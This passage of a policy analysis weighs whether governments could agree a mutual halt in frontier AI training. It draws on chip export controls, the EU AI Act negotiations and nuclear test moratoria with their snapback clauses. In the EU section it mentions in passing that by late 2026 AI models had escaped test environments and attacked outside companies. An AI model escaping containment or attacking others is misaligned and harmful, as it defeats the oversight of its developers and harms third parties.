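A threat to withhold H200 chips is weak, however, because Beijing already discourages its companies from buying them. By May, American officials had approved purchases by about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to the Fudan researchers. That would have allowed up to about 750,000 in total. By November Bessent was still reporting few orders, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own supply. Controls on better chips, chipmaking machines or rented computing power abroad would hurt China more, though each would also give China more reason to become self-reliant.

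If the threat extended to wider trade, China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths and magnets that American manufacturers need. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, argued in the DigiChina forum that escalating to de-escalate had become a "dead end", because each control invited retaliation and neither side gained stable leverage. The record supports Goldstein and Salib slightly more than Triolo's argument does, because mutual pressure did lead to mutual restraint. In October 2025, after both governments had threatened each other's supplies, they agreed in Busan, South Korea, to avoid major new escalations. But neither side can yet tell whether the other is secretly training a model, whereas both could easily check whether chips and magnets were still being shipped.

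The Shenzhen summit also counts somewhat against Triolo's fear of endless retaliation. Xi met Trump three days after the new chip limits and still agreed on human involvement in military decisions. But the limits didn't bring an agreement on pacing, and no official publicly offered to lift them in return for one.

The proposal's main practical weakness is that the administration has tightened chip controls to preserve the American lead rather than to bargain for a halt. If the United States will restrict chips whether or not China agrees to a halt, Beijing gains nothing by agreeing. To use the controls as leverage, Washington would have to offer to ease some of them once inspectors confirmed that Chinese developers had stopped. It could ease them in stages and restore them if China cheated.

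The deal Goldstein and Salib want is mutual, so the United States would also have to stop its own developers. An agreement that let China reach the same capability ceiling would address Beijing's objection to second place without any threat. But the United States would have to let its lead disappear, and the Trump administration has so far refused even a slowdown that leading US companies requested.

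## European governments and their own AI companies in the EU AI Act

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding duties on general-purpose AI models out of the European Union's AI Act, largely to protect two young companies. This is the closest case outside the United States and China of governments defending national champions against an AI safety rule. None of the three had a frontier developer, but they hoped to have one.

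### How three governments came to oppose binding duties

An EU law needs the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the law and helps broker a compromise. General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, became the hardest subject in the AI Act negotiations. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* traced most of the changes in the table.

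| Date | Who proposed it | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | No separate rules; duties depend on how people use the AI |
| May 2022 | France, then chairing the Council | Extra safeguards whatever the use |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Binding duties for all such models |
| Autumn 2023 | Commission | Light duties for most, stricter ones for the most capable |
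| Mid-November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| November 19, 2023 | Commission | An extra non-binding code for the most powerful |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council (final deal) | Transparency for all, binding extra duties for the most powerful |

The talks nearly collapsed in November. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early after two member states asked to withdraw the planned approach. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP that he would have put the law's chances that day at 10% at most.

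The three governments then circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would have to publish a model card describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. An official body could check the cards, but penalties might follow only if developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct without correcting the problem, and only after an impact assessment. The governments argued that the risks lay in applications of AI, so the law should regulate those rather than the technology itself. Applied consistently, that principle rules out any training halt, because a halt triggered by a model's capabilities applies before customers use the model.

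The three governments also opposed an early plan that would have spared European companies. The Decoder reported that this plan made the code binding only on major providers, mainly American ones, and that the governments feared customers would then trust smaller European providers less. A safety duty can make customers trust the companies it binds, so an exempt company may lose business. A training halt would not bring that benefit, and European governments might well welcome one that stopped only the American leaders and let their own companies catch up.

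### The influence of Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in France in April 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that Mistral had only 22 employees but met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was founded. The German AI company Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and state secretaries between June and November 2023.

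The group is not a neutral observer, but ministers said much the same in public. At an Aleph Alpha press conference, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe would not have won much if it had "the best regulation but no European companies". He also worried that very large companies could comply with the Act more easily than small ones. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, argued that innovation had to come before regulation and named Mistral as a promising company.

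In 2022, while he was France's digital minister, Cédric O wanted more regulation and was willing to accept different rules in Europe and the United States. By October 2023 he was a part-owner and adviser of Mistral, and he warned that the Act could "kill" the company.

France also changed its mind, having proposed regulating the models themselves eleven months before Mistral existed. Italy, which had no leading AI start-up to defend, was the least prominent of the three opponents, according to Bertuzzi (2024). Both facts suggest that having a leading AI company of their own made governments more hostile to the rule. But ChatGPT came out between France's two positions and raised the commercial stakes for everyone, which could have changed France's position regardless of Mistral. Britain, which the Act did not bind, was also refusing to regulate AI in the short term for fear of harming innovation.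 The companies probably better explain how hard France and Germany fought the rule than why the two governments had doubts about it at all.

### What the EU adopted

After 36 hours of negotiation in December 2023, Parliament and the governments agreed on two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them have transparency duties. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

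The law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A modern AI chip might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in roughly 29 days. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the stricter tier if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American FRONTIER Act, but developers who cross it must complete paperwork and testing, not stop training.

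In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was the only model in the world above the threshold. If so, the compromise put the heaviest duties on one American company and none of them on the European champions. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final law "perfectly manageable".

Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023) reports that President Emmanuel Macron still objected to the EU's AI rules on December 11. He complained that the EU risked regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and that the British would not face the same restrictions. He said Europe would have to re-examine the rules if they caused it to lose leaders or pioneers. That condition resembles a snapback clause, except that the trigger would be commercial loss, which is much easier to allege than cheating by a rival.

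French officials spent January 2024 looking for enough allies to win concessions or reject the deal. Blocking an EU law of this kind takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have about 47%, so they needed only one small partner. Once Germany decided to support the deal, France and Italy were left with about 28%. Italy then dropped out as well, and all 27 governments approved the law on February 2.

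France attached conditions, and Briganti (2024) reported that it above all wanted Europe not to fall behind as it had with the internet and social platforms. Foo, reporting for Reuters, wrote that France had secured protection for trade secrets and a lighter administrative burden. Bertuzzi's account makes the concessions look smaller, because Belgium, which was chairing the Council, had refused to make significant changes to the text. France was mostly asking for lenient implementation, including a review of the threshold and criteria for systemic risk. It had good reason to ask, because any European company that caught up with GPT-4 would probably cross the threshold too.

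### The delays of 2025 and 2026

Just over a year after Mensch called the law manageable, Mistral asked the EU to suspend it. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) reported that more than 45 organisations wanted a two-year delay, including for the rules on the most powerful models. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the US Mission to the EU had also pressed the Commission to shorten its draft code of practice for model developers and delete parts of it, and that Europeans had to worry about higher tariffs.

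The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 anyway. The EU instead delayed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, policing and health care. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* gave the new dates, which governments confirmed on June 29, 2026.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
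| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | No change |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The official reasons were administrative. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also adds restrictions, including a ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and gives the EU's AI Office more control over products that companies build on their own models. The 10²⁵ threshold remained in the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, current to July 27, 2026.

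These reasons are believable, but concern for European industry could also explain why the high-risk rules were delayed and the rules for model developers were not. Many European manufacturers, banks and hospitals use AI in ways the Act treats as high-risk, whereas few European companies train models near the frontier. Delaying the high-risk rules therefore helped far more European organisations than delaying the rules for model developers would have. Mistral did not get the delay it wanted, so a national champion has limited influence when most member states have no champion of their own.

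### Differences from a training halt

The Act's duties take up developers' staff time and reduce their secrecy, a far smaller burden than losing months of training. The duties also apply equally to foreign companies, since the Act covers any firm offering AI products or services to Europeans (Fortune, 2025). Mistral and OpenAI therefore face the same rules when they compete for a French customer, whereas a one-sided halt would bind only one of them.

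The Act largely leaves training itself unregulated. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from sale in Europe, but it cannot order a company to end a training run. The Act also exempts AI made solely for military, defence or national security purposes, which gave European security establishments little reason to oppose it.

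EU voting rules made the Act easier to pass than a halt treaty would be. France gave way because it was about to lose a vote. A majority of other states could not impose a treaty on the United States or China, because either could refuse to sign.

Since governments fought even a light rule that treated rivals equally, they would probably fight a one-sided halt much harder. However, the dangers were mostly predictions in 2023, whereas by late 2026 models had escaped test environments and attacked outside companies, which could weaken that resistance. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress on global AI governance might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The European talks took place without one, so they are a poor guide to what governments would accept after a disaster.

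### States with no frontier leader of their own

Most countries would lose little from a halt. They have no leading developer to stop, their businesses could keep using existing models, and their computer networks would face less risk from new models. Britain, the most active of these governments, has not asked for a halt, although governments in this position might be expected to support one most strongly.

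On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors.

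A government could read the power to "step in" as a power to stop training, but the proposal does not specify what capabilities would trigger a halt, who could order one or how it would end. That vagueness will make the proposal easier to sign, because even the governments most opposed to a halt could endorse all four guardrails without changing what their companies do.

Burnham's description of the danger would justify something stronger. He said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on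 more powerful systems. If that is right, outside checks may find that a model is unsafe without giving its developer any way to fix it, leaving only the choice of whether to stop.

Britain also has more to lose than most countries without a leading AI developer of their own. Google DeepMind is based in London, although the American company Alphabet owns it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. The government is thus asking other countries to act with it, much as the United States does, though Britain has a far smaller share of the industry to protect.

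Support for binding limits is easier to find outside the British government. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the UK should lead a pause on the most advanced models. Pope Francis, then head of state of Vatican City, asked governments in December 2023 for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, and both Britain and the United States signed it. The convention requires each party to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but it leaves the decision to each party and does not cover training.

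### Whether they could move Washington or Beijing

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Brokers help when both sides want a deal but distrust each other, and neither Washington nor Beijing has yet shown that it wants one. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thought Britain could lead on global guardrails but needed both powers to join. The writer Sebastian Mallaby was more pessimistic about Europe's independence, saying in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe would have to follow the American lead on regulation.

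The EU's main leverage is its market of about 450 million people. It could refuse to admit any model whose developer had ignored a halt. An American company would then have to weigh European sales against its position at the frontier, and might keep its newest model out of Europe while continuing to train. The US government could respond with tariffs. The threat of exclusion would have little effect on a military project or a Chinese company that earns most of its money at home.

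The Netherlands has more leverage over the industry, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding these machines would slow the growth of computing power over years, but chips already in data centres would keep working, so it is badly suited to enforcing a halt of a few months. ASML is also unlikely to support a halt, since it signed the 2025 letter asking for the AI Act's suspension and became Mistral's largest shareholder two months later.

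These states could contribute more to making a halt work once the United States and China wanted one. Neither power would readily accept tests designed by the other, but Britain's AI Security Institute already evaluates both American and Chinese models. Beijing might object that the institute works closely with its American counterpart. A panel that also included testers from countries such as Brazil or Singapore would then be easier to accept. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) found these middle powers increasingly aware that they need to cooperate.

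Their consent would also matter because training can move to other countries. If a halt bound only developers based in the United States and China, investors could fund a new company elsewhere, which could hire some of the idle researchers and rent chips in a country that had not joined the halt. A government with no AI industry to protect might be tempted to acquire one, as France and Germany were in 2023.

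## Nuclear test moratoria, one-sided and reciprocal

Nuclear-armed states began three long halts in weapons testing between 1958 and 1992, each on different terms. In 1999 the US Senate voted on a treaty that would have made the last one permanent. These halts are close precedents for a halt in AI training because weapons designers used tests to find out whether new ideas worked, and each government had to consider what its rivals might learn while it held off testing.

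| Halt | Who stopped | Who was ahead | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | The United States, Britain and the USSR | The United States | Almost three years | The USSR resumed |
| 1985–87 | The USSR alone | Neither clearly | Almost 19 months | The USSR gave up waiting for the United States |
| 1992 onward | The United States, after the USSR and France | The United States | 34 years so far | It continues |

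### The parallel halt of 1958–61

The three nuclear powers held 231 tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The United States had carried out nearly 200 tests since 1945 and the USSR about 80. In March 1958, just after finishing a large series, the USSR announced that it would stop testing unilaterally. The United States went ahead with a series it had been about to begin, so the Soviets resumed testing in September. All three powers hurried through their remaining tests and stopped by early November, while their diplomats negotiated a treaty in Geneva.

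President Eisenhower had heard conflicting advice about how a test halt would affect the American lead. The physicist Edward Teller told him in 1957 that more tests could produce bombs with almost no fallout, and the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted warheads for new missiles. Eisenhower's science advisers argued in April 1958 that a mutual halt would preserve the lead.

The halt had no agreed text and no inspectors. Experts in Geneva had designed a network of about 170 control posts on land, but nobody built it. Each side relied on its own seismometers and on aircraft that collected radioactive dust. During the halt, in 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory ran 35 hydronuclear experiments, in which the chain reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The US government decided that these did not count as tests. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would likewise have to decide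 whether small training runs count.

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, but promised to give notice first. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account, describes whether to resume testing as the dominant arms control question when President Kennedy took office in 1961. The Joint Chiefs wanted to test again, but a panel of scientists told Kennedy in August that there was no urgent technical need to do so.

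The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had vowed for months not to be the first to resume testing, according to Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961). But the physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that Khrushchev had told weapons scientists on July 10 that tests would restart in the autumn. The first test came on September 1. An official American chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, gives estimated yields of 30 and 50 megatons for two October explosions. Khrushchev said Western threats over Germany had forced him to resume, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, and he rejected an offer to ban atmospheric tests.

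The United States responded with a small underground explosion on September 15. It did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes Kennedy's complaint that the Soviets had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation".

A snapback clause would not have helped Kennedy much, because he was already free to test on September 1. He lacked devices and ships ready for a large series. An AI developer could similarly use a halt to assemble chips and training data, then start a run on the day it chose to leave. Requiring notice of such preparations would protect the other side better than a right to retaliate.

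### The Soviet halt of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. By then the two arsenals were roughly comparable. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the USSR had just finished its own tests and that American security depended on continuing to test.

Gorbachev repeatedly changed the terms of the Soviet moratorium in 1986. In March he promised not to test until the next American explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*. In April, after two American tests, the Soviet government said it was free to resume testing, the newspaper reported in *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*. But it did not test, and in August Gorbachev extended the halt until January 1, 1987. A State Department spokesman responded that a moratorium was "not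 in our security interests", according to *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

The USSR gained some political benefits from stopping its tests unilaterally. Time's *Disarming Tiff* described an unexpected public relations advantage within weeks of the halt. In 1986, Soviet scientists let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that nobody could check a ban. That August, the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year if the USSR observed the same limit. Negotiators dropped the provision before Reagan and Gorbachev met in October.

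The halt also caused worry at home, even in a state that censored its newspapers. According to an American analysis in the Reagan Library, Gorbachev went on television to answer letters from Soviet citizens who feared stopping while the United States continued testing. He called their alarm justified and assured them that the leadership knew whom it was dealing with.

On December 8, 1986, a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, proposed that the USSR resume nuclear testing after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). Their draft resolution gave the Defence Ministry and a military-industrial commission one week to submit plans for tests (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986). In a public statement ten days later, the USSR said that the United States had carried out 24 tests during the Soviet halt and that it could not show unilateral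 restraint "indefinitely", the Los Angeles Times reported. The United States tested on February 3, 1987, and the USSR on February 26.

The USSR therefore continued its moratorium through at least 24 rival tests before ending it. This is the clearest case of a nuclear power accepting a one-sided halt for more than a year, but Gorbachev could end the halt at any time, and the USSR kept its existing arsenal throughout.

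### The American halt of 1992 and its snapback clause

When Congress acted in 1992, the United States would no longer be the first to stop testing. The USSR had last tested in October 1990, and Russia continued the halt. France stopped in April 1992, apparently surprising its own military, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and American tests mainly checked the safety and reliability of existing warheads.

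In June the House voted 237–167 for a one-year halt that would lapse if a former Soviet republic tested, according to the League of Conservation Voters. On August 3 the Senate voted 68–26 for a stricter measure by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell. It stopped all tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more, mostly for safety, and ended testing after September 30, 1996.

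The weapons laboratories argued mainly that testing was needed to reduce the risk of accidents. The Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992) shows Senator Bennett Johnston reading out a paper from the Livermore laboratory, which warned that most of the planned stockpile would lack modern safety features, such as explosives that are very hard to set off by accident and plutonium cores that resist fire. Adding these features to old designs required tests. Johnston also submitted a list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons. The sponsors answered this argument by reserving most of the 15 permitted tests for warheads receiving the new features. President Clinton later extended the halt and used none of the tests.

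President George H. W. Bush objected to the measure but signed it on October 2, because it was part of a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas.

The amendment as first introduced had no exception to the 1996 cut-off. The final law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, bars underground tests after that date "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", at which point the prohibition is lifted. France and China held their last declared tests before the deadline. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, so the statutory ban ended less than two years after it took effect.

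The United States still did not test. Presidents of both parties kept the moratorium as a matter of policy (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025). The clause allowed the government to resume testing but did not require it to, and no president thought an Indian or North Korean test was a good reason to resume.

The clause was also badly matched to the danger it addressed. India's tests did not threaten the American lead, but they released the United States as fully as Russian tests would have. The text does not set a minimum size for the foreign test or specify who decides whether one has taken place. If an AI halt copied this wording, a small company in a country outside the agreement could release every party from the halt by starting one training run. A more durable clause would specify which rivals count, what size of run counts, and who judges the evidence.

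### Safeguards in exchange for consent

US military leaders had already bargained over test limits. In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the USSR agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better monitoring of other countries. The Senate approved the treaty by 80–19.

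The conditions secured consent partly by weakening the treaty's effect on the arms race. After 1963 the United States tested only underground, but it carried out about two-thirds of its 1,054 tests in that period. Fallout dropped, but weapons development continued. An AI halt could similarly allow military development to continue if governments exempted classified training runs to win military support.

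Under the bargain of the 1990s, the United States replaced nuclear tests with other research. Clinton's stockpile stewardship programme, begun in 1993, uses supercomputers, laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing parts to judge whether warheads still work. In August 1995, when he accepted a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size, Clinton added safeguards for the laboratories, monitoring and readiness. He also promised to consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for a weapon essential to deterrence. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep the right to conduct small explosions but accepted the package.

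Some of these promises are still expensive. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government requested $4.2 billion for stockpile research, technology and engineering in fiscal year 2026. By May 2024, the laboratories had conducted 34 subcritical experiments, in which nuclear material does not sustain a chain reaction. The laboratory directors and the commander of US nuclear forces assess the stockpile every year.

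Readiness to resume testing received less attention. The official goal is still to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, but the government has not funded readiness as a separate programme since fiscal year 2010. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that complying with environmental, health and safety rules would take longer than restoring the equipment. The president could waive these rules by declaring a national emergency.

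The equivalent package in an AI agreement might guarantee the Pentagon computing for its existing models, fund safety research and reserve chips for a restart. Simulating a 1980s bomb more accurately does not make it more powerful. AI safety research would be harder to separate from progress, because an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also reveal how to train a better one.

### The Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty

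The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996, and Clinton signed it that month. It bans all nuclear explosions but can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it. The Senate rejected it on October 13, 1999. It needed 67 votes and got 48, with 51 senators against and one voting present.

The objections came more from former officials and doubts about the science than from the generals. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the treaty with Clinton's safeguards, as did four of his predecessors. Six former defence secretaries opposed it, arguing that confidence in the stockpile would erode without tests. The three laboratory directors told senators that stewardship was going well but that its most important tools would not be ready for years. Opponents could use this testimony to argue that the United States would be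 giving up tests before it had a proven replacement.

The other large objection was that verification might fail, and a reciprocal halt could secretly become one-sided. A state can muffle the shock from a small device by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia laboratory, warned senators that the United States would be at a disadvantage if it stopped testing completely while others tested just below the level that monitors could detect.

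Party politics also contributed to the treaty's defeat. Republican leaders scheduled the vote with less than two weeks' notice, and 62 senators asked to postpone it. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty. With more time, the administration might have won over some others, but probably not the 19 it needed.

The Senate's vote against the treaty did not restart testing. The government would not accept a permanent ban, but it kept observing the same restriction voluntarily because a president could end it without breaking a treaty. Senators gave up very little by voting no, since Russia and China were not testing openly either. If an AI treaty were rejected, a voluntary halt might not last, because developers would have commercial reasons to resume training at once.

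### President Trump's order to test "on an equal basis"

On October 30, 2025, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing. Russia had recently announced tests of a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, as Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* notes, so it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of delivery systems. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions (Fortune, 2025).

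The president's 2025 testing order surprised specialists, and the laboratories had not asked for it. Their directors had certified the stockpile a few weeks earlier, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). CNN reported in November that officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, hoped to persuade the president to adopt their approach. In 1961, by contrast, the security establishment pressed a hesitant president to resume testing.

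The State Department then gave a justification. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that Russia had repeatedly broken its moratorium. He also said that China had set off a nuclear device on June 22, 2020, and had hidden it by decoupling, a method of weakening the seismic signal. He called the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint".

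China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests. The public evidence is inconclusive. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reported that the CTBT's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, but could not determine their cause. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. Norwegian seismologists found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake.

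The doubt may last because a country can make a test look smaller by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in an underground cavity. Liang cites the National Academies' estimate that a cavity in rock reduces an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not done so or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification.

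The benefit a state could get from such a test matters as much as whether monitors would notice it. According to the same study, explosions below 100 tons help mainly with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve some designs. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that argues for a firmer response to Russia, quoted a former head of US defence intelligence as saying that Russia's approach to testing had helped its warhead development. If the intelligence is right, Russia has gained from its approach, but the gain has not visibly changed the nuclear balance.

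The American lead is again the main argument against resuming tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, Siegfried Hecker, a former Los Alamos director, argued that new American tests would free Russia and China to test too and catch up. China has conducted 45 known tests, less than a twentieth of the American total, and would probably learn more from each new one than the United States would. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found the same view among other specialists. Eisenhower's science advisers made essentially the same argument in 1958.

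The administration has continued to prepare. Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said in August 2026 that suspected Chinese tests justified preparations for explosive testing. On September 30, NNSA (2026) announced that it had detonated chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. By early October, the United States had still not carried out a nuclear explosion. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) proposed that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary technical measures at their test sites until the treaty enters into force.

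"Equal basis" amounts to a snapback rule that the president applies based on American intelligence, without needing an international body to confirm that China cheated. The same could happen in an AI halt. If the US government suspected a secret training run that inspectors could neither confirm nor rule out, the halt would last only as long as the president preferred it to resuming training.

### When states were willing to stop first

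States stopped testing first when they expected to lose little by waiting and could resume fairly quickly. The USSR had just finished a test series when it stopped in 1958, and it kept its test sites and crews when it stopped again in 1985. In 1992, the United States had more test data than any other country and no major new warhead that it urgently needed to test.

| State | Starting point | Time to first underground or atmospheric test |
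|---|---|---|
| USSR, 1961 | Khrushchev tells scientists that tests will resume | 53 days |
| United States, 1961 | Kennedy orders underground tests | 10 days |
| USSR, 1986–87 | Officials propose resuming | 80 days |
| United States, today | A presidential order | 24 to 36 months (official goal) |

The expected losses from a halt seem to have mattered more than how quickly testing could restart. In the mid-1980s the United States was testing regularly and could have resumed within weeks, but it refused to stop because it wanted new warheads and was exploring X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Since the 1990s its ability to restart quickly has declined, yet it has kept its halt. The promise to stay ready to test helped win the military's consent at the beginning, but the belief that rivals would gain more from renewed testing has probably done more to sustain the halt.

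### Why a halt in AI training would cost more

A state that stops nuclear tests keeps its weapons. After the Soviet Union's testing moratorium of August 1985 to February 1987, its missiles could destroy American cities as surely as before, whatever the United States had learned from its own tests in the meantime. Deterrence requires a force that can survive an attack and retaliate, and a state doesn't lose that force because its rival has a slightly better warhead.

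A developer that stops training also keeps its existing models, but much of their military and commercial value depends on how they compare with a rival's. A better hacking model may find flaws that an older one can't find or repair. In the earlier worked example, a six-month national halt cut the American lead over China from eight months to two. The Soviet halt lasted about three times as long, and a halt of that length would put China almost 11 months ahead.

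Nuclear testing also produced diminishing returns, and after a thousand explosions, one more taught American designers little. AI developers expect the opposite, because each generation of models may speed up work on the next. Of the three halts, the 1958–61 one best matches this situation, because warhead and missile technology was still changing quickly. It was also the one that ended with a sudden, carefully prepared Soviet return to testing. The quarrel over Berlin makes it hard to know how much the pace of technology contributed, but American officials who expect AI to keep accelerating would have good reason to fear a repeat.

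## The Kyoto Protocol and the INF Treaty, which left rivals unbound

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. Neither agreement limited China, and American presidents gave that as a reason for rejecting both. They also objected to the cost of cutting emissions and to Russian cheating on the missile ban.

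The Senate has several times approved an agreement that bound a rival more lightly than the United States, so a narrow scope doesn't always prevent approval.

| Agreement | Who had lighter limits than the United States | Result in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | USSR, for five years | Approved 88–2 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | China (no limits) | Approved 93–5; abandoned in 2019 |
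| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Developing countries, for ten years | Approved 83–0 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Developing countries (no limits) | Never submitted to the Senate |
| New START, 2010 | China (no limits) | Approved 71–26; expired in 2026 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | China, which starts its cuts ten years later | Approved 69–27 |

### The Senate's condition for a climate treaty

In April 1995, the members of the UN climate convention agreed in Berlin to negotiate new emission limits for industrial countries only. The other 129 members, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea, would take on no new commitments. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, wrote a resolution against this plan before the final talks in Kyoto.

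The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) stated that the United States should not sign an agreement limiting industrial countries' emissions unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" in "the same compliance period". It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had 65 sponsors and passed 95–0 on July 25. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists five senators who did not vote, three of them sponsors.

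The first condition required developing countries to "limit or reduce" their emissions on the same schedule as developed countries, but it did not demand equal cuts, so China could have promised slower emissions growth. A Senate that applied this standard to AI might accept a deal in which American developers stopped and Chinese developers only slowed down, as long as both obligations began together. A capability trigger that applied to every country would be a harder case, because it would formally bind China but would not restrict Chinese developers at first.

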